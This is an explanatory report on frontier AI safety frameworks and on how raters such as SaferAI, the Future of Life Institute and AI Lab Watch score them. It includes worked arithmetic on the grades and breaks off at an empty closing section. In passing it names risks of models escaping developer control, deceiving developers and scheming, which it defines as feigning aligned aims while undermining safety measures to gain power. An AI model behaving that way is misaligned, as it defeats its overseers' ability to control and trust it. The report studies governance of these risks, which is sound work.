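# Ratings of frontier AI safety frameworks and whether they produce a race to the top

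## What are frontier safety frameworks, and who grades them?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had one. Companies use different titles for them, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

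Companies write these policies for themselves, and did so voluntarily for the first two years, before rules in the European Union and California began to call for them. Outside groups responded by publishing scorecards that compare companies by giving each a letter grade or a percentage for safety. These groups, called raters, mostly hope that companies will start to compete for good grades. The grades are public, but it is much harder to establish whether they have changed what any company does.

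### What a framework contains

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides a framework into four parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. This means a company should name the harms it worries about, decide how much danger is too much, describe its safeguards, and settle who makes the decisions.

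The companies' frameworks cover many of the same risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the three most common risk areas as biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up AI development. Some companies also cover models that copy themselves from server to server, manipulate people on a large scale, or deceive their own developers. Cohere is an outlier because its framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are serious but mostly not the kind of catastrophe the other companies mean.

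The second part usually consists of capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger specified safeguards once a model reaches them. Most of these safeguards are either security measures or deployment measures. Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without restrictions. Deployment measures, such as filters on inputs and outputs, limit what ordinary users can do with the model.

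OpenAI's rule on biology shows how the pieces fit together. In the version that METR excerpted in December 2025, a model reaches the threshold labeled "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. To test this, evaluators might ask the model expert-written laboratory questions, or see how much further novices get with the model than without it. The rule adds requirements only if the model reaches the threshold. OpenAI then promises not to release the model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to have appropriate security in place while development continues. A higher threshold, "Critical", applies to a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process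 without a human. At that level, OpenAI promises safeguards during development, even if it has no plan to release the model.

Anthropic had a very similar threshold at the time. It covered models that could "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

Two honest evaluators could look at the same trial and disagree about whether the help was "meaningful" or the risk "sufficiently" small. Stelling and colleagues want a stricter standard that ties a measurable indicator of risk to a measurable indicator of control. For example, a company might state that if novices using the model complete more than a given share of a laboratory protocol, its filters must stop a given share of skilled attempts to get around them. It should also explain why meeting the second number keeps the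 remaining risk below a limit it has declared in advance. If it can't meet that number, it should stop developing or deploying the model until it can. Without this pause commitment, the other requirements would have little force, because a company that crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready could miss its schedule and carry on.

The frameworks are often vague about who decides whether the threshold has been crossed. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the company's accounts of how severe harm could come about. But expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), one of the main scorecards, urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override that group. The reviewers also could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Stelling and colleagues found that, across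 the twelve frameworks, only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer.

### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic became the first company to adopt one on 19 September of that year. Its policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, with stricter precautions at each higher level. Anthropic promised to pause the training of larger models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them but could not yet follow the required precautions. It left the higher levels largely undefined and admitted that the policy had an element of "building the airplane while flying it". The company wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government that autumn, that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

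Governments took up the idea the following spring. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korea announced jointly in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They included the big American developers as well as Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The commitments are voluntary, but the full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is demanding. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, setting out the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model below the thresholds, the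 company would "not develop or deploy" it at all.

The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", provided they publicly explain the changes and the reasons for them. There was no penalty for ignoring the commitments. In the government's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

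Compliance was uneven when the French summit opened on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had been recording companies' progress in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that the tracker showed six companies in full compliance, four in partial compliance and six falling short. The Midas Project's press release, published in the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short on* (2025), named Mistral, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not fully kept their commitments.

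The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that at least twelve companies had frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. The Seoul deadline fell during that increase and is a more obvious explanation for it than any scorecard.

By METR's count in December 2025, the twelve companies with frameworks were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All but Magic and Nvidia were among the original sixteen signatories of the Seoul commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, also lists six companies that signed the commitments, in Seoul or later, but had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had published a safety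 framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute gathered its evidence in June 2026. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, two other large Chinese developers, had none either, and neither had signed in Seoul.

Publishing a framework also doesn't show that a company has kept its Seoul pledge. The hardest promise in the pledge was not to develop or deploy an unsafe model, but METR found conditions for halting deployment in only nine of the twelve frameworks, and for halting development in eight. Cohere, which signed the pledge, included neither in its framework.

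### The raters

The first comparative grades came out before most of these documents existed. On 27 October 2023, days before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published 42 recommended practices for frontier developers. At the government's request, six companies released their safety policies the same day. Fifteen researchers then scored the policies against the practices in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues), published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. A company got two points for meeting a practice, one for maybe meeting it and none for failing. Anthropic came first with 82% of the possible points, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75% each, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%.

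These scores are much higher than any later raters have given, but the reviewers were measuring something else. The 42 practices ranged well beyond catastrophic risk, and some were easy to satisfy. All six companies met the one about conducting research to advance AI safety, and the reviewers suspected that its wording was too loose. The scores also depended on how well a company had answered the government. Anthropic lost points on data auditing because the reviewers thought it had misread the request as covering only user data. Still, the review identified the gap that mattered most for what came later, which was that only Anthropic had published a policy for scaling up its models responsibly. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called on the other companies to make such a policy a priority.

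One of the review's co-authors, Zach Stein-Perlman, later launched AI Lab Watch in 2024. He ran the website alone, with no funding or organisation behind it, listing actions that AI companies should take and scoring the companies on each. He rebuilt it in 2025, but wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining it in September 2025.

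SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their study, specialises in risk management. It first rated companies in October 2024 and most recently updated its ratings in July 2026. It rates the frameworks themselves, comparing them with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It also works for some of the companies it might grade. Its founder, Siméon Campos (2025), described it in *The EU Code of Practice* as an adviser to governments and companies, and mentioned that it had co-written G42's framework. SaferAI's researchers later scored that framework as one of the twelve.

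The best-known scorecard is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. FLI dates the first edition to November 2024, when a panel of experts graded six companies. The fourth edition, in July 2026, covered nine. Frameworks are one of the Index's six domains, which also include current harms and whistleblower protection, so a company's overall grade is a weak measure of its framework. FLI takes its framework indicators from SaferAI and part of its research tracking from AI Lab Watch, but its own panel does the grading. FLI is also openly a campaigning organisation. When the July 2026 edition came out, with Anthropic in first place on a C+, FLI's chair Max Tegmark said AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

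### The hope behind the grades

A race to the top is competition that gives each developer reason to match or exceed its rivals' safety practices. In a race to the bottom, each developer has reason to lower its safety practices because its rivals do. Worry about a race to the bottom is older and easier to explain. Safeguards take time and money, so a company that adopts them may fall behind one that doesn't.

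Anthropic has written that it hoped its 2023 policy would start a race to the top by encouraging other companies to introduce similar policies. The raters want to show how companies compare in that race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues used the same phrase in 2023 to explain why they were comparing companies. Stelling and colleagues add some reasons to expect such comparisons to work. When one company commits to a measure, its rivals can no longer easily claim that the measure is impractical, and a poor public score may hurt a company when it is hiring or dealing with regulators. Stein-Perlman was less sure. He had wanted AI Lab Watch to attract attention, but concluded shortly before the launch that it was not on course to do so.

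Imitation can also lower standards. When Anthropic loosened its safety policy in 2026, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, worried in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

If ratings produce the race to the top that raters hope for, then since 2023 low scores should have led companies to add evaluations or safeguards they would not otherwise have added, or the frameworks should have settled on a common minimum that every leading developer now promises to meet, or both. Timing alone can't show that low scores caused a change. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework before the end of 2023, soon after the Leverhulme reviewers had taken points off for the lack of one, but it had already announced a team to write it. A common minimum could also come from legislators with no help from raters.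 It is also possible that neither change has happened. The four companies at the top of the July 2026 Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

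## How do the scorecards arrive at their grades?

Each scorecard reduces a company's safety efforts to one number or letter, but the evidence they use differs. SaferAI grades only the text of the framework. FLI's panel also considers safety tests, research, lobbying, reported accidents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. AI Lab Watch (2025) scored what companies were doing about extreme risks and had no category for the framework itself. A company can therefore do well on one scorecard because of things that another does not assess.

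### How SaferAI marks a framework

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI score each framework on 65 criteria, divided among four parts that run from risk identification to risk governance. Each part counts for a quarter of the total. They call the criteria an aspirational benchmark, so scores well below 100% are to be expected. Anthropic's May 2025 policy scored highest, at 34%, which means that its text contains roughly a third, by weight, of what the researchers would like to see. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 with a looser one, which the score doesn't cover.

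Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks, whereas SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, used every public document a company had, including research papers and the reports released with new models. Stelling and colleagues excluded these because a framework is a promise about the future, while a research paper may describe something the company did once and then stopped doing. Counting everything would also have favoured large companies that publish a lot. One odd result is that Anthropic scores 0% for identifying unknown risks. In 2022 it described its work on open-ended red teaming, in which people attack a model to find dangers nobody had thought of, but its framework doesn't promise to keep doing this.

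Each criterion gets one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A 10% means the company barely mentions the subject, 25% that it covers part of it with few details, and 50% that it has a structured approach with important gaps. The marks are closer together at the ends of the scale because the researchers wanted to distinguish no mention from a bare mention more finely than they distinguished between middling answers.

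A company that writes "we will" scores higher than one that writes "we may", because a framework should let outsiders check a company's plans before the danger arrives, and they can't check a plan that the company has left open. But the researchers don't seem to apply this strictly. On the criterion for halting work when safeguards fall short, OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds and xAI's statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" both got 50%, although Stelling and colleagues describe xAI's statement as heavily hedged.

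Companies can earn credit on some criteria in two ways. For security measures, the researchers average two marks, one for how precisely the company defines the measures and one for its evidence that they would be enough. They then use either this average or a separate mark for outside verification, whichever is higher. Anthropic's average was 40% and its mark for outside verification was 25%, so they used the 40%. Under this rule, promising outside verification raises a company's score only if the mark for it exceeds the average.

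One researcher scored the first three parts of every framework and a second scored governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency across companies, and the team kept revising until few disagreements remained. For each of the 780 scores (12 frameworks on 65 criteria), SaferAI publishes the passages it relied on, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disputes a score can see which sentence lost it points.

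The grades don't measure whether a company's promises are any good. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that could score well for defining capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

### One criterion worked through

Risk tolerance is the most risk that a company is willing to accept. SaferAI assesses how a company defines it using three increasingly difficult criteria. The easiest requires a company to state clearly the maximum risk it will accept in each risk area. The company can use a measure, such as economic damage for cyberattacks or deaths for biological weapons, or describe a scenario instead of giving a number. The second criterion adds probabilities. The hardest requires an entirely numerical tolerance, with severity multiplied by probability. SaferAI's example is less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million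 in economic damage per year.

Meta did best on the easiest criterion, with 75%, because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. xAI got 50%. It gives a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but does not set a tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind got 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining what that means.

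No company did well on the harder criteria. Meta got 10% for probabilities because it said it hoped that sharing its approach would help people quantify risks, which seems generous. Every company scored zero for a fully numerical tolerance.

These three marks count equally, so Meta's average is (75 + 10 + 0) / 3, or about 28%. This average makes up 80% of the mark for risk tolerance. The other 20% is for how the company chose its tolerance, for example by consulting the public or regulators, and Meta got zero for that. Its mark for risk tolerance is therefore 0.8 × 28, or about 22%. Risk tolerance makes up 35% of risk analysis and evaluation, which is a quarter of the total, so risk tolerance contributed about 2 of Meta's 21 points.

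Under the same arithmetic, a pause commitment counts for little, since SaferAI's criterion on halting development or deployment carries 3.25% of the total weight. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the highest mark on it, 50%, so any of them could have deleted the commitment and lost only about 1.6 points out of 100. The commitment matters more than that in practice, because the other requirements have little force without it, but a weighted sum can't reflect that dependence.

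### The total and the peer ceiling

SaferAI averages the four parts to get the overall score. Anthropic scored 26% for risk identification, 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, 41% for risk treatment and 49% for risk governance:

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25, reported as 34%

OpenAI's four scores average 33.25%, one point behind the leader. Raising one mark from 25% to 50% on the easiest risk tolerance criterion adds about 0.6 points to a company's total, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between those two marks is not always sharp. If two such marks had been decided differently, OpenAI could have come first.

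SaferAI also calculates what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any company has on every criterion. This is the peer ceiling. Each company's score is a weighted sum of its own marks, and the ceiling is the same sum with the best marks from anywhere:

company's score = sum over all criteria of (weight × that company's mark)

peer ceiling = sum over all criteria of (weight × highest mark of any company)

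The imaginary company would take its security measures from Amazon, its risk committee from G42, its safety advisory group from OpenAI and its whistleblower protections from Anthropic. The published ceilings for the four parts are 47%, 28%, 54% and 75%, which average 51%. A company that copied whole parts instead of single provisions would score at most 37.5%, by taking risk identification and risk analysis from OpenAI and risk treatment and governance from Anthropic.

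The published ceiling of 28% for risk analysis and evaluation looks wrong. It equals OpenAI's own score for that part, which would make sense only if no other company had beaten OpenAI on any criterion in it, and several did. G42, for example, got 90% for the security standards it ties to its capability thresholds, while OpenAI got 10%. Applying SaferAI's weights to the best mark on each criterion gives a ceiling of about 39% for this part and about 54% overall. The published overall ceiling of 51% is therefore probably about three points too low, though this doesn't affect any company's own score.

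### How FLI's panel grades a company

The Future of Life Institute's Index is much broader. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: six for risk assessment, nine for current harms, four for safety frameworks, four for existential safety, four for governance and accountability, and ten for information sharing. The risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have run, such as controlled trials of how far a model helps people cause harm. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. SaferAI, which supplied the four framework indicators, also shared the evidence behind its own ratings.

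FLI picked the nine companies largely from Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, as it stood in April 2026. It also looked at whether companies were still investing in frontier models, and required at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of the company's continuing research.

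FLI's staff then collected public evidence up to 3 June. They prioritised the companies' own documents and used investigative journalism for practices the companies had not disclosed. To fill gaps in the public record, they also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, about half of them on whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had responded to earlier surveys.

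The staff arranged this evidence in grading sheets and sent them to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The sheets included summaries of the relevant rules in China, the European Union and several American states, which FLI offered as background and not as a marking scheme. Each expert graded only the domains that suited their expertise and gave every company one letter grade per domain. FLI asked them to grade against an absolute standard rather than against the other companies.

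The experts could decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. This makes a big difference in a domain like current harms, which combines benchmark results, watermarks on AI-generated content, user privacy and military work. Two reviewers could agree on every fact about Anthropic and still give it different grades, if one gave the most weight to its benchmark results and the other to its military contracts. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between consistency and expert judgement. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and publishes only the averages, so a C+ could mean that every reviewer gave a C+, or that some gave an A and others a D.

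FLI calculates the overall grade by averaging the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaging the six domains. A domain with four indicators therefore counts as much as one with ten. Safety frameworks make up a sixth of the result. If Anthropic had raised its framework grade from B- to A, its overall score would have risen by only about 0.2 on a scale where an A is worth 4.

### Why FLI's letters don't add up

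FLI converts letters into numbers on the scale that American universities use. The Future of Life Institute lists only whole letters on its web page, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, but the full report has a finer scale in which a B+ is 3.3, a B is 3.0, a B- is 2.7, and so on. Anthropic's six domain grades were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

FLI reported 2.66. The difference is probably due to rounding, since FLI would have averaged the reviewers' grades before converting each domain's average to a letter. Repeating the calculation for all nine companies suggests how FLI rounded.

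| Company | Average of the six published letters | Score FLI reported | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | F |

The reported score is higher every time. If FLI had rounded each domain to the nearest letter, some of the reported scores should have been lower. It seems to round down, so a company gets a letter only after reaching that letter's full value. The overall grades fit this too. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but it got the C+.

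Rounding down makes small differences look larger than they are. OpenAI scored 2.28, just 0.02 short of the C+ it received in the previous edition. Every score below 0.7 is an F, so xAI (0.65) and Mistral (0.33) get the same grade, while Alibaba Cloud, only 0.22 above xAI, gets a higher one. The numerical scores are more informative than the letters, but with so few reviewers per domain, differences in the second decimal place mean little.

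### One author's judgement

For AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman scored seven companies himself from public information, without a panel or survey. He weighted each action on his list by its current importance for safety and by how informative it was, so an important practice could count for little if the available evidence didn't reveal much about it.

In the July 2025 version of AI Lab Watch, risk assessment carried 27% of the weight. Preventing scheming came next with 21%. Scheming here means that a model pretends to share its developer's aims and undermines safety measures in order to gain power. Safety research that could help other companies had 14%, preventing misuse had 12%, and so did preparing to protect a model's weights and code from the world's most capable hackers. The remaining weight went to sharing information about risks (8%) and planning (6%). Anthropic's score, with the categories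 in that order, was:

0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14 = 27.5, reported as 27%

More than 21 of those points came from risk assessment and research. The other five categories made up 59% of the weight, but Anthropic earned only 6 points from them. Most of those five categories were about preparing for more dangerous models than the ones companies had in 2025, and no company did well. The highest score for preventing scheming was Google DeepMind's 8%. Meta scored 5% in total, and nearly 4 of its 5 points came from research.

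Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights largely judgement calls and wrote that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers". When he announced the site's redesign in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader asked why it displayed so many numbers if he didn't feel great about them. He answered that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. SaferAI describes in writing what its marks mean, which partly answers that question for a single criterion, but a weighted total is harder to interpret on any of the scorecards.

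The scores are also hard to compare over time. Stein-Perlman redid AI Lab Watch's content from scratch for its May 2025 version, so a difference between a company's 2024 and 2025 scores could come from his new criteria rather than from anything the company did. He stopped maintaining the site that September, so its scores don't reflect any frameworks that companies revised in 2026.

### GovAI's case against a single grade

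In 2024, shortly before SaferAI and FLI published their first ratings, researchers at GovAI proposed a method that would produce no overall score. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, suggested grading each framework on seven criteria:

- **Credibility:** would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it?
- **Robustness:** does it allow for surprises and for safeguards that fail?
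- **Feasibility:** how hard are the commitments to meet?
- **Compliance:** how likely is the company to meet them?
- **Empowerment:** do the people who carry out the framework have enough resources and independence?
- **Transparency:** can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them?
- **External scrutiny:** do independent experts review the framework and audit how the company applies it?

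The rubric has 21 indicators to help with these judgements. To judge credibility, for example, graders look for a clear explanation of how the company's measures reduce risk, empirical evidence for that explanation, and agreement among experts. They give each criterion a letter grade from A to F, including E. The grade depends on how fully the framework meets the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the company's effort is in proportion to the stakes. An unchanged framework could therefore presumably get a lower grade if models became much more dangerous.

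Alaga and colleagues illustrated the rubric with invented frameworks and left the grading of real ones to others. They described three ways to do it:

- **Survey:** independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade every criterion, and the organiser averages the results. This is the cheapest option, but a rigid questionnaire can miss details that matter.
- **Delphi study:** experts fill in the survey, read anonymised summaries of one another's reasons, discuss them in a workshop and then revise their grades. This exposes them to arguments they hadn't considered. It also takes a lot of time, and people may defer to the most prominent expert in the room.
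- **Audit:** graders get confidential documents and interviews with key staff. They can learn far more this way about whether the company has the people, money and incentives to follow its framework. The cost is higher, and the whole exercise depends on the company's cooperation.

None of the scorecards is an audit. FLI's panel resembles the survey, but it has seven experts instead of 20 and covers a much wider subject. SaferAI's researchers discuss their marks with one another, as in a Delphi study, but they all work for the same organisation.

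GovAI objects to an overall grade because strength in one area shouldn't make up for failure in another. Alaga and colleagues give the example of a framework with an F for credibility, an F for robustness and an A for everything else. It would be clear, well staffed and thoroughly checked, but it wouldn't keep anyone safe. On FLI's number scale, its seven grades would average 2.86, or a B-, which is better than any company's result in the July 2026 Index.

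If someone does want a total, Alaga and colleagues suggest multiplying instead of adding. They group the criteria into effectiveness (credibility and robustness), adherence (feasibility, compliance and empowerment) and assurance (transparency and external scrutiny), and offer this as a possible formula:

(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

Because the formula multiplies the scores, a framework that scores zero for effectiveness would score zero overall. The weights don't affect the ranking, though, because they multiply every framework's result by the same constant. To make effectiveness count for more than assurance, the weights would have to be exponents.

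All three scorecards add up their component scores, so in FLI's Index, Anthropic's B+ for information sharing helps offset its D+ for existential safety. An average is defensible as a rough summary of how responsibly a company behaves, but not as an estimate of how likely the company is to prevent a catastrophe, because a single missing safeguard can be enough to cause one.

### What earns a better grade

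Publishing a good study of how to detect scheming could have raised a company's score on AI Lab Watch, and it counts towards one of FLI's four indicators for existential safety, but it adds nothing to the company's SaferAI score. Changing "may" to "will" throughout the company's framework should raise that score straight away, even if nobody at the company does anything differently. Stelling and colleagues recognise that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

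FLI also gives credit for some fairly easy steps. Five of its ten information-sharing indicators cover voluntary cooperation: reporting to the G7, signing the EU's code of practice, keeping the Seoul commitments, answering FLI's own survey, and endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Keeping the Seoul commitments is demanding, but a company can answer a survey without making any model safer. The answers do give FLI's reviewers information they couldn't otherwise get.

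The scorecards also differ in how they treat companies without a framework. SaferAI leaves them out. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for safety frameworks, although neither had published one, and gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F. FLI explains that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own choices, so its framework grade does not depend only on a company's framework.

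A strict promise could also raise a company's grade under one method and lower it under another. SaferAI rewards firm commitments to stop when safeguards fail. Under GovAI's rubric, the same commitment would earn credit if it made the framework more likely to work, but might lose some for feasibility if the company was unlikely to keep it. GovAI's approach seems better, but it requires the grader to know what the company is able and willing to do, and a published framework reveals very little about either.

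## Do the raters agree, and can they see what companies do?

Five companies appear in both the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues and FLI's July 2026 Index. Both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last of the five, and differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas FLI's panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. AI Lab Watch also put Google DeepMind ahead, with 20% to Meta's 5%.

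### Why the raters disagree about Meta

A couple of borderline marks could reverse the one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings. Google DeepMind scores higher on risk treatment, 27% to Meta's 20%, but Meta is ahead on the other three parts. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's result to how much it commits to on paper. In its framework, Meta describes specific ways a catastrophe could happen, such as a model carrying out a whole cyberattack on a well-defended corporate network, and aims to map the steps that could lead there. Its commitments on monitoring models after release are also more detailed. Google DeepMind relies more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", which score lower under SaferAI's rules.

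None of this could help Meta on AI Lab Watch, which scored companies' actions and had no category for frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) panel grades companies' safety frameworks and their practices in separate domains. In the grades FLI reported in July 2026, Google DeepMind did better on risk assessment (C+), which covers the tests companies have run, than on its framework (C). Meta did worse on risk assessment (D+) than on its framework (C-). On FLI's numerical scale, Google DeepMind leads Meta by only 0.3 on frameworks, but by 1.0 on risk assessment, 1.3 on current harms (a C against a D-) and 1.4 on information sharing.

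Stelling and colleagues conclude that the scorecards measure different things and therefore complement each other. That is a good explanation for most of the disagreement, but not all of it. The Future of Life Institute's panel grades frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and evidence, and it still put Google DeepMind slightly ahead of Meta. The gap was wider in the institute's December 2025 edition, which gave Google DeepMind a C+ on frameworks and Meta a D+. The panellists could weight the indicators as they liked, so some of the disagreement must be about what makes a framework good.

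The order of Meta and xAI has been even less stable. SaferAI scores Meta five points above xAI. But according to *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), FLI's December 2025 edition ranked xAI fourth, Z.ai, which had no framework, fifth, and Meta sixth. Seven months later, FLI ranked Meta fourth and xAI seventh.

The agreement about Anthropic and OpenAI is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters borrow from each other. The Future of Life Institute included SaferAI's framework grades in its July 2025 edition. The institute's panel now does its own grading, but a company could still lose marks on both scorecards if SaferAI's researchers missed a passage in its framework.

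### Promises and practice

Companies control most of what the raters see. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has trouble telling poor safety practices from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. For example, it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely publish the details. It looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is a poor substitute, because a company could thoroughly test whether its model can break into other people's computers and still leave the company's own computers badly defended.

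For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chooses indicators on which public information reveals meaningful differences between companies. This gives the grades a firmer basis, but it also lets a company improve its grade by disclosing more. OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in the July 2025 edition, which FLI attributed partly to OpenAI sharing information for the Index.

A company may also break a promise that a rater has already given it credit for. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally describes a new model and its test results. Stelling and colleagues cite this as a failure to follow through, because xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. The case isn't quite clear-cut, since the framework was only a draft until xAI published the final version in August. But the draft also contained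 specific capability thresholds, which xAI later removed, and Grok 4 performed above the ones for cyberattacks. SaferAI's ratings assume that a company will do what its framework says, so the missing model card did not lower xAI's score.

Google DeepMind had a similar dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune (2025) reported that the company published a simplified six-page model card three weeks after releasing the model to the public as a "preview". British lawmakers called the delay a "failure to honour" a commitment Google had made at an international summit. They also complained that the card had no substantive detail about external evaluations, and that Google wouldn't confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing. Google DeepMind defended its conduct. A scorecard that marks only frameworks can't take any of this into account.

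SaferAI's scores can also underrate a company, because one with strong internal practices and a thin framework will get a low score. Stelling and colleagues accept this, but reply that they chose practices which companies ought to document publicly. Detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, which they consider part of the accountability a framework should provide. This is a fair defence of the score as a measure of accountability, but a weaker one of the score as a measure of danger, because writing a practice down doesn't in itself make anyone safer.

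SaferAI's criteria also give companies credit for making a commitment, whether or not it is a good one. A company could earn most of the credit by promising third-party audits, then hire auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find problems. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detecting this would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work.

Some of the scoring is a matter of opinion. SaferAI guards against this mainly by publishing its reasons, while the Future of Life Institute (FLI) relies on averaging several reviewers' grades. FLI acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements and that its focus on documented practices may undervalue things like safety culture.

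AI Lab Watch depended on the opinion of one person, Stein-Perlman, who was open about not trusting his numbers very much. In the discussion under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader liked the breakdown of each company's position but asked him to drop the percentages, calling it "silly to give a score based on guesswork". Someone who had worked on the site's design replied that without the scores readers would face a huge amount of prose, and that readers could use the scores to decide where to look, usually where companies differed most or where a score was unusually high or low. That is a good reason to show scores, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

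### What the companies say

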